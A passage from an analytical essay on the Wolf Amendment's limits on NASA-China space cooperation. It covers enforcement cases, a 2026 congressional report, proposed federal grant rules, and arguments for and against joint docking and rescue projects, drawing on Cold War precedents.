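| Activity in a NASA-funded project | NASA's position |
|---|---|
| A paper whose authors all work at US or Chinese institutions | Bilateral, so NASA money cannot support it |
| A paper that also has authors from other countries | May count as multilateral and be allowed |
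| A joint project in which the two sides exchange no money | Not allowed |
| Employing a Chinese citizen who has no affiliation with a Chinese institution | Allowed |
| Attending a large international conference in China | Generally allowed |
| Using data that a Chinese body has made public | Allowed |
| Signing an agreement with a Chinese organisation to obtain data | Not allowed |

The line between bilateral and multilateral projects is poorly suited to the fear of technology transfer, because a Chinese engineer who works with an American for two years learns the same things whether or not a colleague in Portugal joins them. It better fits the concern about China's standing, since a project with a dozen members does not present China as America's chosen partner in the way that a two-country mission would.

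### Where the clause came from

American suspicion of space work with China grew out of commercial launches. In the 1990s US companies paid to launch satellites on Chinese rockets, some of which failed. In May 1999 a House committee chaired by Christopher Cox, a California Republican, alleged in a report that Chinese intelligence had stolen design information on advanced American thermonuclear weapons. The committee also found that technical information that US satellite manufacturers shared in connection with launches could have helped China improve its intercontinental missiles.

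The Cox Report's second allegation concerned the American companies' help in finding out why Chinese rockets had failed. The same kind of exchange about failures had made Apollo–Soyuz safer, but here it risked teaching a missile power's engineers how to make rockets reliable. Customers wanted the rockets carrying their expensive satellites to work, so commercial interest conflicted with secrecy.

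On 11 January 2007 China destroyed one of its old weather satellites with a missile. The test scattered thousands of pieces of debris through a busy region of orbit. It also showed that China could attack the satellites that US forces rely on, and made it harder to accept claims that its space programme was peaceful. In 2010, before NASA's head, Charles Bolden, travelled to Beijing, Representative John Culberson of Texas wrote to President Obama expressing "grave concerns" about the aims of China's programme and opposing any cooperation in human spaceflight without approval from Congress.

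In his 2026 foreword, Wolf explained his motives by citing first China's human rights abuses, then its lack of transparency and its efforts to acquire foreign technology for military and strategic purposes. He also called it "unconscionable" to spend billions on research that would then be shared with a country that stole American work and might turn it into weapons. Wolf wrote this fifteen years after the amendment was passed, to argue for stricter enforcement, but his reasons match the two certification tests.

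The human rights motive is a case of linkage, which means making cooperation in one field depend on the other side's conduct in another. It is unusual because the text sets no terms for lifting the ban. Even if China released political prisoners or opened its space programme to inspection, the restriction would remain until Congress dropped it. The certification test is narrower still, since it concerns the records of the particular officials Americans would meet. The clause therefore works better as a refusal to associate with Beijing than as a way to change its conduct.

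### A conference, a spacecraft and some Moon rocks

The first well-known dispute over the clause arose because NASA read it too broadly. In 2013, officials at NASA's Ames Research Center in California refused to admit Chinese nationals to an upcoming conference on Kepler, a space telescope that searched for planets around other stars. Several senior American astronomers withdrew in protest, some with their whole research groups, and the British Astronomer Royal, Martin Rees, called the ban a "deplorable 'own goal'".

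Wolf agreed with the protesters' reading of the law. He wrote to Bolden that the restriction covered bilateral meetings with the Chinese government or Chinese-owned companies, and that the Kepler conference was multilateral. NASA reversed its decision and admitted that it had been wrong to exclude individuals who did not represent their government. The staff's caution is understandable, because admitting the wrong visitor could mean breaking federal law, while turning away an astronomer would not lead to a congressional hearing.

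NASA has used the certification route when the scientific benefit was clear and contact with China was limited. In January 2019, the Chinese craft Chang'e-4 made the first landing on the far side of the Moon. NASA wanted its Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter, already circling the Moon, to observe the site. It certified the activity to Congress, coordinated the observation with China without either country handing over equipment, and shared the data with researchers worldwide.

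Americans who wanted lunar samples from the Chang'e-5 mission had to deal directly with the Chinese space agency. The mission brought about 1.7 kilograms of rock and soil back from the near side of the Moon in December 2020, and in 2023 China invited foreign scientists to apply for some of it. Late that year, NASA certified to Congress that researchers it funds could apply. The permission covered only Chang'e-5 samples and left the general ban in place. In April 2025 China approved applications from two American universities, Brown and Stony Brook, and several institutions elsewhere.

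The certification was easier to defend in this case because the rocks went from China to the United States and could not reveal how American spacecraft work. NASA still had to go through the whole procedure, and the result did not carry over to the next mission. When Chang'e-6 returned the first samples from the far side of the Moon in June 2024, NASA's lawyers had to look again for a legal way to get access to them.

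### The prosecution of Anming Hu

The clause contains no criminal penalty, but a researcher who conceals a Chinese affiliation can face charges of fraud or making false statements. Anming Hu was the first academic to stand trial under the China Initiative, a Justice Department campaign against economic espionage. Hu, a Canadian citizen born in China, was an associate professor at the University of Tennessee, Knoxville, and had ties to the Beijing University of Technology. Federal agents arrested him in February 2020, after following him for 21 months without finding evidence of spying.

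Prosecutors brought three counts of wire fraud and three of making false statements. They argued that Hu had hidden his Beijing affiliation and so caused his university to falsely assure NASA that it was complying with the China restriction. Their case depended on reading "China or any Chinese-owned company" to include Chinese universities. NASA had adopted that reading in a 2012 circular, which it distributed internally and which was no longer active by 2016. Hu had told his university about his work in Beijing more than once, and a university grant administrator had assured him by email that the restriction did not apply to faculty.

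At the trial, an FBI agent admitted that he had wrongly described Hu to the university as a Chinese military agent. The jury could not agree on a verdict, and the judge declared a mistrial in June 2021. The government decided to retry Hu, but on 9 September 2021 Judge Thomas Varlan acquitted him of every charge, finding that no rational jury could have concluded that Hu meant to defraud NASA. The university reinstated Hu in February 2022.

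Varlan based his ruling on what Hu had intended, so he did not settle how far the clause applies to universities. The ruling showed how hard it is to convict a researcher for misleading NASA about a rule that his own employer had misunderstood.

Later cases in which the government recovered money were against universities instead. In November 2022, Ohio State University settled civil claims over a professor's undisclosed foreign affiliations. The claims involved funding from NASA and two other agencies. The Justice Department's announcement did not mention the Wolf Amendment, although the Select Committee thinks a violation probably came up in the investigation. The University of Delaware's settlement in December 2024 directly involved the amendment. The government alleged that the university had caused NASA to break the ban by failing to disclose that a lead researcher on a 2020 grant worked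 for a Chinese university, belonged to a Chinese talent recruitment programme and received Chinese state research money.

### The Select Committee's count

In February 2026 Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, and Senator Charles Grassley asked NASA for its records on the Wolf Amendment. Northwestern University's *NASA Compliance Updates* attributed the renewed interest in the fifteen-year-old rule to closer oversight by congressional leaders. The Select Committee published its findings on 14 May.

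NASA reported fewer than 50 certifications over the life of the clause, or about three a year, covering conferences, meetings and some work in science and aeronautics. For comparison, the committee's staff searched a publications database for papers that credited NASA in their acknowledgements and whose authors all worked in the United States or China. They found more than 2,000 from the past ten years. They then removed papers that had only used public NASA data and those with extremely long author lists. The committee gives no exact total for the rest, but says "hundreds" may have involved violations of the law.

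Some of its examples are strong. A 2026 paper on satellite images taken by day and night had authors at NASA headquarters, the University of Washington and the University of Hong Kong, and cited two NASA grants. According to its contribution statement, the Hong Kong researcher wrote software and analysed data, and the NASA researcher helped obtain the funding. A 2020 paper listed an employee of NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center alongside colleagues at the Harbin Institute of Technology, which trains engineers for China's defence industry.

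Other examples are weaker evidence. A 2026 paper by authors at Baylor University and two Chinese universities cited a NASA grant that had gone to the University of Michigan, though none of its authors was from Michigan. The committee could only suggest that the Baylor author might have had a share of the grant. Scientists often thank every recent funder, so an acknowledgement does not establish which grant paid for the work. The committee treats such an acknowledgement as a "strong presumption" that the grant covered the collaboration. That is a fair reason to open an inquiry, but the Hu case shows that a court would require much more.

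The comparison between hundreds of papers and fewer than 50 certifications is also inexact, because one certification can cover a whole conference or a class of activities, as the Chang'e-5 one did, and one collaboration can produce several papers. Still, the gap is too wide for these differences to explain fully. University researchers evidently kept writing papers with Chinese colleagues as if the certification procedure did not apply to them.

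The best-documented case concerns a grant to Arizona State University that runs from January 2023 to December 2026. The university passed part of the work to Stanford University, and both certified that the project involved no collaboration with China. A 2024 paper with Chinese co-authors then appeared among the project's reported results. According to the committee, a Stanford professor on the project had not disclosed a position at a research centre under the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which develops China's nuclear weapons. NASA reviewed the grant after the February letter and concluded that several of the certifications appeared to be false.

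The report gives more reason to suspect harm to American security than evidence that it occurred. The committee found that the Delaware researcher had also been the scientific lead on China's first low-cost radar satellite, apparently while he was doing US-funded work. It said the overlap raised the question of whether American money had helped the satellite project, but did not claim to have answered it.

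The law firm Ropes & Gray's *US House Select Committee Releases Report on NASA's Research Security and Enforcement* (2026) points out that the committee is hard on universities. The committee argues that NASA's guidance is too clear for universities to plead ignorance. Yet it devotes a section to cases that the guidance does not resolve, and twice recommends that NASA clarify them. In one case, two postdoctoral researchers at Texas A&M University listed Chinese institutions as well as their American one. Another concerns a campus in Ningbo that operates under Chinese law but belongs to a British university's network. The committee also asks whether a 2019 radar paper by an American university and a Chinese defence laboratory counts as multilateral work because it used public data from Japan's space agency. It suspects not, which seems right, since using Japan's public data does not make Japan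 a partner.

The committee judged NASA less harshly than the universities. It found that NASA had done little to check grants after awarding them, but praised the agency for setting up a research security office and tightening its grant conditions. The accompanying press release, the House Select Committee on China's *Select Committee Releases Report on NASA's Research Security and Enforcement* (2026), quotes Moolenaar as saying the agency had "worked cooperatively". The committee still wants a joint task force of NASA's inspector general and the Justice Department to investigate the papers. It also recommends that NASA cut off, for at least a year, universities that repeatedly break the rule.

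### From one agency to all of them

One of the committee's recommendations would drop the distinction between bilateral and multilateral work and bar federally funded researchers from collaborating with any institution on a US government restricted list. These lists include the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports to named organisations, and Defense Department lists of institutions with military ties. The only exception would be papers with extremely long author lists.

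A ban on work with listed institutions is narrower than the Wolf Amendment because it would let Americans work with a Chinese university that is on no list. It is also wider, because adding a Portuguese colleague would no longer make work with a listed university acceptable. It addresses technology transfer more directly by targeting the partners most likely to pass know-how to the military. The National Science Foundation, which funds much of the basic research at American universities, adopted such a ban in July 2026.

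In late May 2026, the White House budget office proposed a much broader rule on federal grants. *White House proposes new rules giving political appointees final say* (Vergano, 2026) reported that it would let political appointees make the final decision on research grants, which agencies have usually awarded on the advice of other scientists. The Federation of American Scientists' *This Proposed Rule Could Change American Science Forever* (2026) called it "a Big Deal" for any university or laboratory that relies on federal money.

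The rule would also extend limits like those of the Wolf Amendment to every federal agency and every scientist with a federal grant, according to the Washington Post, as cited in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times' *Proposed US rule barring China science collaboration sparks outcry from US scientists* (2026). The Wolf Amendment covers only NASA's grants and two small White House offices. The new rule would reach medicine, physics, agriculture and computing, where American and Chinese scientists work together far more often than on spacecraft.

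Critics think the proposed rule could also restrict multilateral work. Song (2026), in *How Trump's "America First" Administration Could Shut U.S. Scientists Out*, interviewed a physicist who helped discover the Higgs boson, a particle found in 2012 by thousands of scientists from many countries. The physicist argued that the rule would have stifled American participation in that work. The Wolf Amendment, as NASA interprets it, would not have done so because the project was multilateral. Academics in China Daily's *Proposed US rule triggers fears of research decoupling* (2026), another state outlet, warned of a "near-complete decoupling" of the two countries' science. Chinese state media have an obvious interest in publishing such warnings, but the rule also faces opposition within the United States. The public submitted nearly 500,000 comments, and the Washington Post found that about 88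 percent of the 50,000 it analysed were negative.

The budget office first intended the rule to take effect in October 2026. A bipartisan stopgap funding law then temporarily halted its adoption, and the date moved to December. The rule was still not final on 7 December, when McLean (2026) reported on it in *Proposed OMB rule would upend scientific research, experts say*.

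## The view that a narrow joint project is safe

The Wolf Amendment restricts NASA according to who its partner is. Some American engineers, astronauts and analysts think the more important question is what passes between the two sides, which engineers can largely settle in advance. Their argument has four premises:

1. Both sides need the task done, so each has its own reason to do its part properly.
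2. The two sides share only the interface, and each builds and runs everything behind it alone.
3. The shared part uses technology that the rival already has.
4. Export law, which applies to projects of every kind, guards the rest.

If all four premises hold, a government can work with a rival it deeply distrusts, because even a partner that studies everything it sees will learn little. In Grieco's formula, the design keeps the partner's gain close to the state's own, so the project can be worthwhile even for a state with a high k. The third premise matters most here, since the rival could otherwise learn something valuable from an interface.

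American space scientists reached similar conclusions from experience. At an Office of Technology Assessment workshop in May 1984, they linked successful cooperation with the Soviets to specific scientific aims, complementary strengths and instruments that generally raised no concerns about technology transfer.

### Docking with a Chinese spacecraft

Clayton Swope of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, applied this reasoning to China in *Fifty Years Later, Lessons from Apollo-Soyuz for Today* (2025). He proposed that the United States and China confirm that their spacecraft can dock with each other and that American craft can dock with China's Tiangong space station. This would make astronauts safer on the ISS and on any commercial stations that may follow it. Shared rescue procedures would become more useful once both countries have people on the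 Moon. Swope wrote that the work would involve only technology and "operational acumen that China already has".

In *Strategic Trajectories Assessing China's Space Rise and the Risks to U.S. Leadership*, his December 2025 testimony to a House subcommittee, Swope said China would use every new space technology and skill it acquired to give its military an advantage. His two positions are compatible only if the docking work would teach China nothing new. He gives some support for this in the testimony, where he says China has mastered rendezvous and docking and has kept crews in orbit continuously for three years.

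A month earlier, an accident had shown how little NASA knows about Chinese docking equipment. A suspected piece of debris cracked a window of Shenzhou 20, a crewed craft docked at Tiangong. Its crew flew home on 14 November in the newly arrived Shenzhou 21, leaving the next crew with a craft unsafe for re-entry. Some people online urged the American company SpaceX to send its Dragon spacecraft. The Space Review's *Revisiting the Wolf Amendment after 15 years* pointed out that Dragon and Shenzhou use different docking mechanisms, and that working on a fix would itself raise fears of technology transfer.

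James Lewis, who chairs NASA's committee on the international docking standard, could not say whether Chinese equipment meets that standard. He told David (*Space junk strike on China's astronaut capsule*, 2025) that US law stops NASA from even talking to China, so his team relies on what it can find on the internet. The team believes the Chinese design derives from a Russian system that is also the basis of the international standard. If the Chinese version is nearly identical to the Russian one, it could probably capture and latch onto craft that follow the standard. The docked craft could not exchange power, data or fluids, because the standard does not yet cover those connections.

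The station partners have published the standard, so China could compare its own docking ring with it and report the result. The United States would reveal almost nothing at that stage. But a rescue would take more than two craft that can latch together. The engineers David interviewed also wanted compatible radios and spacesuits, and agreed procedures. Dan Hart, a former head of the launch company Virgin Orbit, says in the Atlantic Council's *The case for the United States and China working together in space* that a Chinese astronaut could not supply oxygen to an American in distress without the right connector and pressure settings.

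The table combines these requirements with the kinds of information that NASA and the Soviets had to exchange for Apollo–Soyuz.

| Part of a rescue | What both sides would have to disclose | What this reveals behind the interface |
|---|---|---|
| Joining the craft | Shape, tolerances and loads of the docking ring | Very little |
| Approaching and holding still | Docking targets, sensors, when thrusters may fire | Part of the control system |
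| Talking to each other | Radio frequencies and message formats | Little, on a channel kept for emergencies |
| Opening the hatches | Cabin pressure, air mixture, fire safety of materials | Some of the life-support design |
| Supplying a suited astronaut | Oxygen connectors and pressure settings | A little about the suit |
| Organising the rescue | Who decides, and how soon a craft could launch | How ready each side's rockets are |

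As with Apollo–Soyuz, the Americans might learn more than they gave away, because they know so little about the other side's spacecraft.

The first premise, that both sides need the project, is weaker than it looks, at least for flights near Earth. Grant Cates, a launch specialist at the Aerospace Corporation, told David that the ISS and Tiangong follow such different orbits that a craft at one probably lacks the propellant to reach the other. A rescuer would have to come from the ground, and China says it can launch one within ten days. In November it solved its own problem by sending up an empty Shenzhou 22. Swope's proposal seems better supported by the fact that private missions have less time and money for backup plans, and that crews on the Moon will be much further from help.

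### Hart and Chiao on the safeguards that already exist

Hart defended the fourth premise in a debate with Dean Cheng, an analyst of Chinese security policy. The Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that advises the US government, published the debate as *Should the Wolf Amendment Be Repealed?* (Hart, Cheng and Weeden, 2025). Hart argued that the amendment mostly duplicates two sets of export rules, which together cover nearly every space technology. The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover weapons-related technology, and the Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover less sensitive dual-use goods. Federal agencies also have a list, updated in February 2024, of critical technologies to leave out of any agreement with China.

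Hart added that the amendment has large gaps. It does not restrict the more than $700 billion of annual trade between the two countries, or the contacts that agencies such as the Federal Aviation Administration have with Chinese organisations. Export rules reach much further. The Office of Technology Assessment explained that even in 1985 they covered not only hardware but also technical data and foreigners' access to it inside the United States.

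Hart also complains that the ban removes small steps. Certification takes up the time of NASA's leaders and staff and gives members of Congress a chance to turn a minor project into a political fight, so NASA has little reason to propose one. Payload's *A Debate on the Wolf Amendment* summarised his view as being that even small projects now require a major policy shift. Hart would begin with in-space rescue, exchanges of scientific data and standards for equipment on the Moon. He would have Congress repeal the amendment only after Beijing had taken part in such a step, because one-sided repeal would look like a concession.

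This order of events weakens his complaint a little, because the first projects would have to go through the existing exception. If Swope is right that docking work would give China nothing new, NASA could try to certify it now. But an official would have to certify "no risk" before engineers from the two countries had spent months talking. Hart's case is therefore strongest as an objection to that standard.

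Leroy Chiao, a former ISS commander, had already argued for relying on ordinary safeguards. In written testimony for *From Here to Mars*, a Senate hearing in April 2014, he called China "an obvious addition" to the partnership in human spaceflight, because only China and Russia could then launch people into orbit. He said NASA would handle security and technology transfer exactly as it did with Russia, and that he knew of no improper transfers in either direction. SpaceNews reported that he told the senators he had at first been sceptical about expanding the partnership with Russia.

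Chiao's experience is relevant, but a commander might not have heard about a leak. The Russian case was also an easy test of the third premise, because Russia joined the ISS with more experience running space stations than anyone else. His point about launches no longer applies, since American companies now carry astronauts to orbit.

Senator Marco Rubio objected at the hearing that the People's Liberation Army, China's military, controls the country's space programme. Chiao accepted this but thought it should make little practical difference, because the programme has a clearly separate civil part. Senator Bill Nelson, who chaired the hearing, pointed to the American satellites that flew on Chinese rockets in the 1990s. He said there was "supposed to be a firewall", but China got the technology anyway.

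Nelson's example is a serious problem for anyone who relies on export law. Defenders of a docking project can answer that the satellite companies had a commercial reason to help fix Chinese rockets, but NASA would have none if each country built its own docking ring. That answer is weaker for a full rescue plan. NASA would want to know that a Chinese craft was safe before an American boarded it, and Chinese engineers could learn from its questions about past failures where to look for faults.

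Harvard International Review's *Trouble in the Stars* argues that the ban achieves little because China can get American space technology through US partners such as the European Space Agency. If that is true, it also weakens Hart's argument, because export rules are meant to control what partners pass on.

### How France worked with the Soviet Union

France tested similar ideas for almost two decades, starting with a 1966 agreement with Moscow. By the early 1980s, about a third of France's more than 2,000 space researchers and technicians took some part in joint work. Soviet spacecraft carried French instruments, and in 1982 a French astronaut, Jean-Loup Chrétien, flew to a Soviet station. The newspaper Le Figaro estimated that the Sigma gamma-ray telescope would cost France about 80 million francs on a Soviet satellite and at least 400 million if France worked alone.

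French officials told the Office of Technology Assessment how they controlled technology transfer. A committee drawn from several ministries, advised by the national defence secretariat, examined each proposal using France's narrow definition of sensitive technology. It could restrict Soviet access to people, techniques or equipment. Protective packaging kept Soviet engineers away from sensitive parts. Before a project began, French scientists usually attended a briefing that covered Soviet efforts to acquire Western technology and called the separation of Soviet civilian and military space work a "myth".

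France's space cooperation with the Soviet Union did not depend on trust. In 1983 France expelled 47 Soviet citizens for technological spying, and the joint space work continued.

French officials admitted that the Soviets probably gained some know-how, for example from French data processing, and got to use instruments they would otherwise have lacked. The officials did not think any of this was militarily significant, partly because the Soviets were already advanced in some of the fields concerned. This is the third premise again. But their conclusion also depended on France counting only directly military technology as sensitive, a definition that few leaks would meet.

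The French experience is good evidence that a government can maintain such controls for years and still do valuable science, but much weaker evidence that the same projects would have met American standards. French officials advised the United States against copying these projects, because a joint project between superpowers carries more political weight. They recommended small scientific projects with modest expectations.

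### The dispute over sealed equipment

American officials had more doubts than the French about "black boxes", devices that a partner can connect and operate without seeing inside. One worry was that the Soviets would find out what was inside. The Office of Technology Assessment cited Defense Department and CIA reports to support the view that the United States should not underestimate how well the Soviets copied Western technology.

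Another worry was that the Soviets might use a sealed Western device in a military system, even if they could not reproduce it. Sealing a sensor protects its design but does not prevent the partner from using it. The reports concerned Soviet acquisition of Western technology in general, so they do not establish how often packaging failed to protect technology on scientific spacecraft.

American reviewers sometimes dealt with a doubtful component by lowering its specifications or replacing it. This is safer than sealing the component in a box, because a rival who opens the box gains little, though the experiment may suffer. Swope's proposal could largely avoid the problem, since each country would build its own docking ring and keep it.

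The reviews were a burden. Americans who took part in VEGA, a Soviet-led mission to Venus and Halley's Comet, complained of a "maze" of agencies, although their proposals carried little risk and all eventually won approval. Many participants in earlier projects thought that a larger project would have met resistance, possibly "insurmountable". Hart presents export rules as more efficient than the Wolf Amendment, but if Congress repealed the amendment, NASA would still have to go through reviews like these.

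### Know-how crosses the interface too

Packaging and substitution work for equipment, but they do much less to limit what people learn from each other, which is the weakest point in the argument for a narrow project. To share an interface safely, engineers must also agree on how to test it, what could go wrong and who decides in an emergency. These conversations reveal how each side's organisation works. Critics of Apollo–Soyuz thought the Soviets had learned American management methods this way, although experts never agreed on whether it mattered.

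With China, the most sensitive know-how is probably how to approach another spacecraft, because a craft that can fly up to a docking port can also fly up to another country's satellite. Swope told Congress that Chinese satellites had reportedly manoeuvred to counter American attempts to inspect them. Details of how Dragon's sensors and thrusters behave at close range could therefore interest the Chinese military, even though China already docks its own craft routinely.

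Defenders of cooperation reply that the risk of a joint project should be judged by how much it would add to what China would know anyway. China already runs a space station and manages large programmes. Swope testified that the American lead is in areas such as reusable rockets and the mass production of satellites, which a docking project need not involve. A February 2026 essay in The Space Review, *Tame the wolf, release the panda*, argues that contact would also give Americans insight into how Chinese institutions make decisions and what they intend to do with dual-use technology.

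Too much secrecy also does harm. The Office of Technology Assessment quotes a National Academy of Sciences panel, which warned that a strategy of "security by secrecy" would weaken American technology. The panel saw no practical way to restrict scientific communication with foreigners without also disrupting it at home.

These replies are convincing for the docking ring and emergency procedures, but less so for the approach, where small details may matter to a military that already has the basic skill. Engineers could disclose less by having the rescuer do all the flying while the damaged craft, if it can, holds still with its thrusters off. Each side would then need to know only a few rules about the other's behaviour.

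A joint mission would raise China's standing however it was designed. *Tame the wolf* treats this as an advantage, arguing that Beijing wants to be recognized as a leading space power and would be less confrontational if it were.

Advocates also hope that a first project will lead to others, which the third premise would not cover. In his piece for the Atlantic Council, Hart wants a rescue group to lead to shared navigation and communications on the Moon, and then to agreements on power, habitats and transport. Neither country has yet built a lunar base, so the two would be working on technology that China may not already have. Each further step would therefore need a new argument that it is safe.

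## The view that China should be kept out, and what exclusion has achieved

Supporters of the Wolf Amendment object more to China as a partner than to joint space projects themselves. They think that safeguards good enough for the Soviet Union would fail with China. Dean Cheng makes the fullest case for this view in the debate paper by Hart and colleagues. The 2024 Space Review essay *Is the United States doing enough to engage with China on space* directly attacks the comparison with Apollo–Soyuz.

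Cheng argues that China's army runs its supposedly civil space programme, that China conceals more than the Soviet Union did, and that Chinese hackers make even routine contact risky. The 2024 essay adds a record of stolen American technology. That record raises the worry that China's modern industry may put what it learns to use faster than Soviet industry could. If so, sealed boxes and separate control centres would offer less protection than they did in the Cold War.

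Congress has never seriously tried to repeal the ban. At a November 2025 public debate covered by The Space Review, Cheng said the amendment had support in both parties and that "nobody wants to be seen as repealing it". This support could reflect conviction or fear of blame. The Washington Examiner's June 2026 editorial *Stop letting China exploit NASA research* called for strict enforcement.

Some of the early support for the ban came from a dispute between Congress and the White House over who controls foreign policy. According to Cheng, Charles Bolden, then head of NASA, refused to brief Congress on his visits to China. Bolden later recalled Wolf telling him that "he was going to make us pay". After the ban passed, John Holdren, the White House science adviser, spent about $3,500 on meetings with Chinese officials to assert the president's authority over foreign affairs. Congress responded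 by cutting his office's budget.

### An army in charge of astronauts

Cheng argues that the China National Space Administration is not NASA's counterpart, though it looks like one. The People's Liberation Army staffs China's space infrastructure, and the senior officer who leads the office that manages human spaceflight also heads the army's Equipment Development Department. A joint crewed mission would therefore mean working with an army that carries out cyber espionage against the US government and American companies.

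Cheng points out that Congress has also restricted the Pentagon since fiscal year 2000, barring it from any contact with the Chinese military that might give Chinese forces "inappropriate exposure" to a dozen kinds of activity, including surveillance and military space operations. Without a similar limit, NASA might give Chinese officers some of what the Pentagon has to withhold. But the Pentagon's restriction is narrower than NASA's because it covers only listed subjects. The US military still warns China when objects in orbit may collide.

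The Office of Technology Assessment made almost the same complaint about the Soviets in 1985, when it found no clear line between their military and civilian space work. The main difference is that NASA dealt largely with engineers from Soviet design bureaus, whereas in China it would more often deal with serving officers. The Soviets handled this overlap by setting aside a building for the Americans and taking the staff involved off military work. China could do the same, but its army would have to agree.

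### Secrecy and hacking

Cheng suspects that China hides more about its space programme than any other country does, and considers it much more secretive than the Soviet Union was. Outsiders do not know what China spends on space, and Chinese officials deliberately obscure how the civil agency relates to the army. Cheng reports that they still defend this secrecy by arguing that the weak should not reveal themselves to the strong. Jim Bridenstine, a former head of NASA, complained more mildly in CNN's *This year could mark a space-race tipping point* that there was no transparency, but said that when the Chinese set themselves milestones, "they hit them".

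Cheng's comparison seems too strong given the Soviet record. Moscow did not publicise its budget for Apollo–Soyuz either, passed off a missile designer as a professor, and rarely admitted failures. China reported the damage to Shenzhou 20 while the crew was still in orbit, and its chief lunar designer presented a schedule of test flights at a symposium in Beijing in the autumn of 2026. China seems more open about missions and accidents than the Soviet Union was in the early 1970s, and about as secretive about money and command.

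The argument about hacking is stronger because Apollo–Soyuz offers no real precedent for the problem. Cheng cites Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon, two hacking campaigns that American officials attribute to China. Volt Typhoon broke into critical infrastructure in the United States and kept its access, while Salt Typhoon penetrated telecommunications networks. Cheng asks whether advocates of cooperation would take their own phones and laptops to China, or let Chinese colleagues bring theirs into American space facilities.

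Neither campaign needed a joint space project, and the Wolf Amendment did nothing to stop them. But a joint project would give hackers new connections to exploit. NASA would probably need separate computers and networks, and staff to check them. On a small project, those precautions could cost more than the science is worth.

### What the Soviets took from the West

The Director of Central Intelligence's *Potential for the Transfer of US Space Technology to the Soviet Union* (1984) allows a closer comparison on technology. American intelligence agencies approved the secret estimate that November, and the government declassified it in 2021.

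The analysts described a highly organised Soviet programme for collecting technology. A commission that coordinated weapons development gave collectors detailed lists of what to acquire, with a priority, a budget and the most likely source for each item. It then reviewed how much money and time the results had saved. The collectors included the KGB and the Academy of Sciences, NASA's official partner in Apollo–Soyuz, and Soviet officials treated all collection as intelligence work. If Chinese scientists do collect technology for the state, as some Americans suspect, NASA has faced that problem before.

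Most of what the Soviets collected was public. The analysts estimated that well over half of the aerospace material was unclassified, and that NASA documents and studies by its contractors were the most important source. By 1971 the Soviets had extensive data on the space shuttle, but a leading engine institute showed little interest in it. In 1973 the institute was translating hundreds of shuttle documents, and the analysts concluded that Moscow decided to copy the orbiter that year or the next. Engineers were preparing for Apollo–Soyuz at the time, but the analysts based their conclusion on the shuttle documents and on construction at Soviet factories. In June 1982 NASA released data on how the shuttle's surface heated in flight. NASA later estimated that the data could save the Soviets the equivalent of $750 million in research and development.

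Stolen technology was much smaller in volume but, item for item, did more for Soviet military programmes. The analysts identified about 300 companies in 30 countries that traded illegally with the Soviets. In the estimate's second volume, the Director of Central Intelligence listed Soviet systems that had copied Western designs or benefited greatly from them, including the GLONASS navigation satellites, a network for relaying satellite data, and a radar tested on cargo craft.

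The analysts were also more worried about scientific exchanges than the French officials who ran them. They called cooperation with the United States and France "a significant source of technology transfer". One example was PIRAMIG, an imaging system with French components that flew on the Salyut 7 station. Part of the passage remains secret, so the public cannot judge what military use the Soviets made of the system. The analysts expected future Soviet weapons to benefit from Western methods of quality control and management. This supports the view that Moscow had learned such methods from Apollo–Soyuz.

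By the estimate's rough measure, a new technology the Soviets took usually needed five to ten years to appear in a weapon in service, because designers wanted proven components before they began development. In a few recent cases it had taken two or three years.

Neither Cheng nor the 2024 essay gives a similar figure for China. The essay lists the 1990s scandals involving the American companies Hughes, Loral and Lockheed Martin, and the case of a Chinese national caught in 2019 smuggling controlled spacecraft components. These cases are good evidence that China wanted the technology, but not of how fast its engineers could use it.

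The claim is still plausible. The Office of Technology Assessment was somewhat reassured by research suggesting that scientific exchanges gave the Soviets little that they could absorb and improve. China has far more experience of making advanced goods for world markets, so its engineers could probably make more use of a conversation about testing or quality control. Of the four worries, faster absorption would most directly weaken the case for a narrow joint project, but it has the least evidence.

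### A rival that is growing stronger

The 2024 essay also stresses that Moscow cooperated because it was weak. The Soviet Union was falling apart and needed partners, and Washington gained by drawing Russian talent and money into the International Space Station (ISS) and away from weapons. China is not weak, so the essay concludes that a joint project could easily "bite back".

This fits the 1990s much better than 1975, when the Soviet Union was a superpower with its own space station in orbit. It is still the best-supported contrast between China and the Russia that joined the ISS. If Lieshout was right that states care most about small gains as they approach parity, Americans have more reason to worry about helping China today than they had to worry about helping Russia in the 1990s.

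Two other points in the essay do less to distinguish the Soviet Union from China. The first is that Moscow resumed testing anti-satellite weapons soon after Apollo–Soyuz. This is a reason to doubt that a joint mission restrains anyone's armed forces, but it makes the Soviet Union look more like China, which destroyed one of its own satellites in a weapons test in 2007. The second is that the United States and China have no history of working together in space and so no trust. That objection is circular as long as American law stops them from building such a history. NASA's engineers also had little first-hand knowledge of Soviet spaceflight when they flew to Moscow in 1970.

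### What China has done since 2011

Opponents of the ban reply that China has thrived in space without NASA. *Did Exclusion Ignite China's Drive to Compete in Space Station Technology?* (Hung, 2022) traces the development of China's space stations. *China Plans "Two Launches, Lunar Orbit Rendezvous" to Land Taikonauts on Moon* (Smith, 2026) compares the timetable China presented for its lunar landing with NASA's. The table also includes China's robotic missions.

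| Date | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Launches Tiangong-1, a temporary test station | Completes assembly of the ISS with its partners |
| 2016 | Launches Tiangong-2, a second test station | |
| January 2019 | Makes the first landing on the Moon's far side | |
| December 2020 | Brings back samples from the near side | |
| 2021 | Launches the permanent Tiangong station, about a fifth the size of the ISS | |
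| June 2024 | Brings back the first samples from the far side | |
| February 2026 | Tests the launch escape system of Mengzhou, its new crew craft | |
| April 2026 | | Sends four astronauts around the Moon on Artemis II |
| 2027 (planned) | Uncrewed Mengzhou flight in Earth orbit | Artemis III, a crewed test of docking with lunar landers in Earth orbit |
| 2028 (planned) | Uncrewed test landing on the Moon | Crewed landing on the Moon |
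| 2029 (planned) | Uncrewed rehearsal of the whole landing mission | |
| 2030 (planned) | Crewed landing on the Moon | |

China also wants a permanent lunar settlement by 2040, but it has had setbacks too. On 23 August 2026 it announced that Chang'e-7, a robotic mission to look for water ice near the Moon's south pole, would miss that year's launch window. Scientific American's *China is going back to the moon in search of water ice* (2026) gave 2027 as the new date and a storm as the probable cause. A short delay would not have been enough because the lander relies on solar power, and *What Delayed China's Moon Mission?* (David, 2026) cites a Chinese estimate that the site has especially good light for only about 100 days a year.

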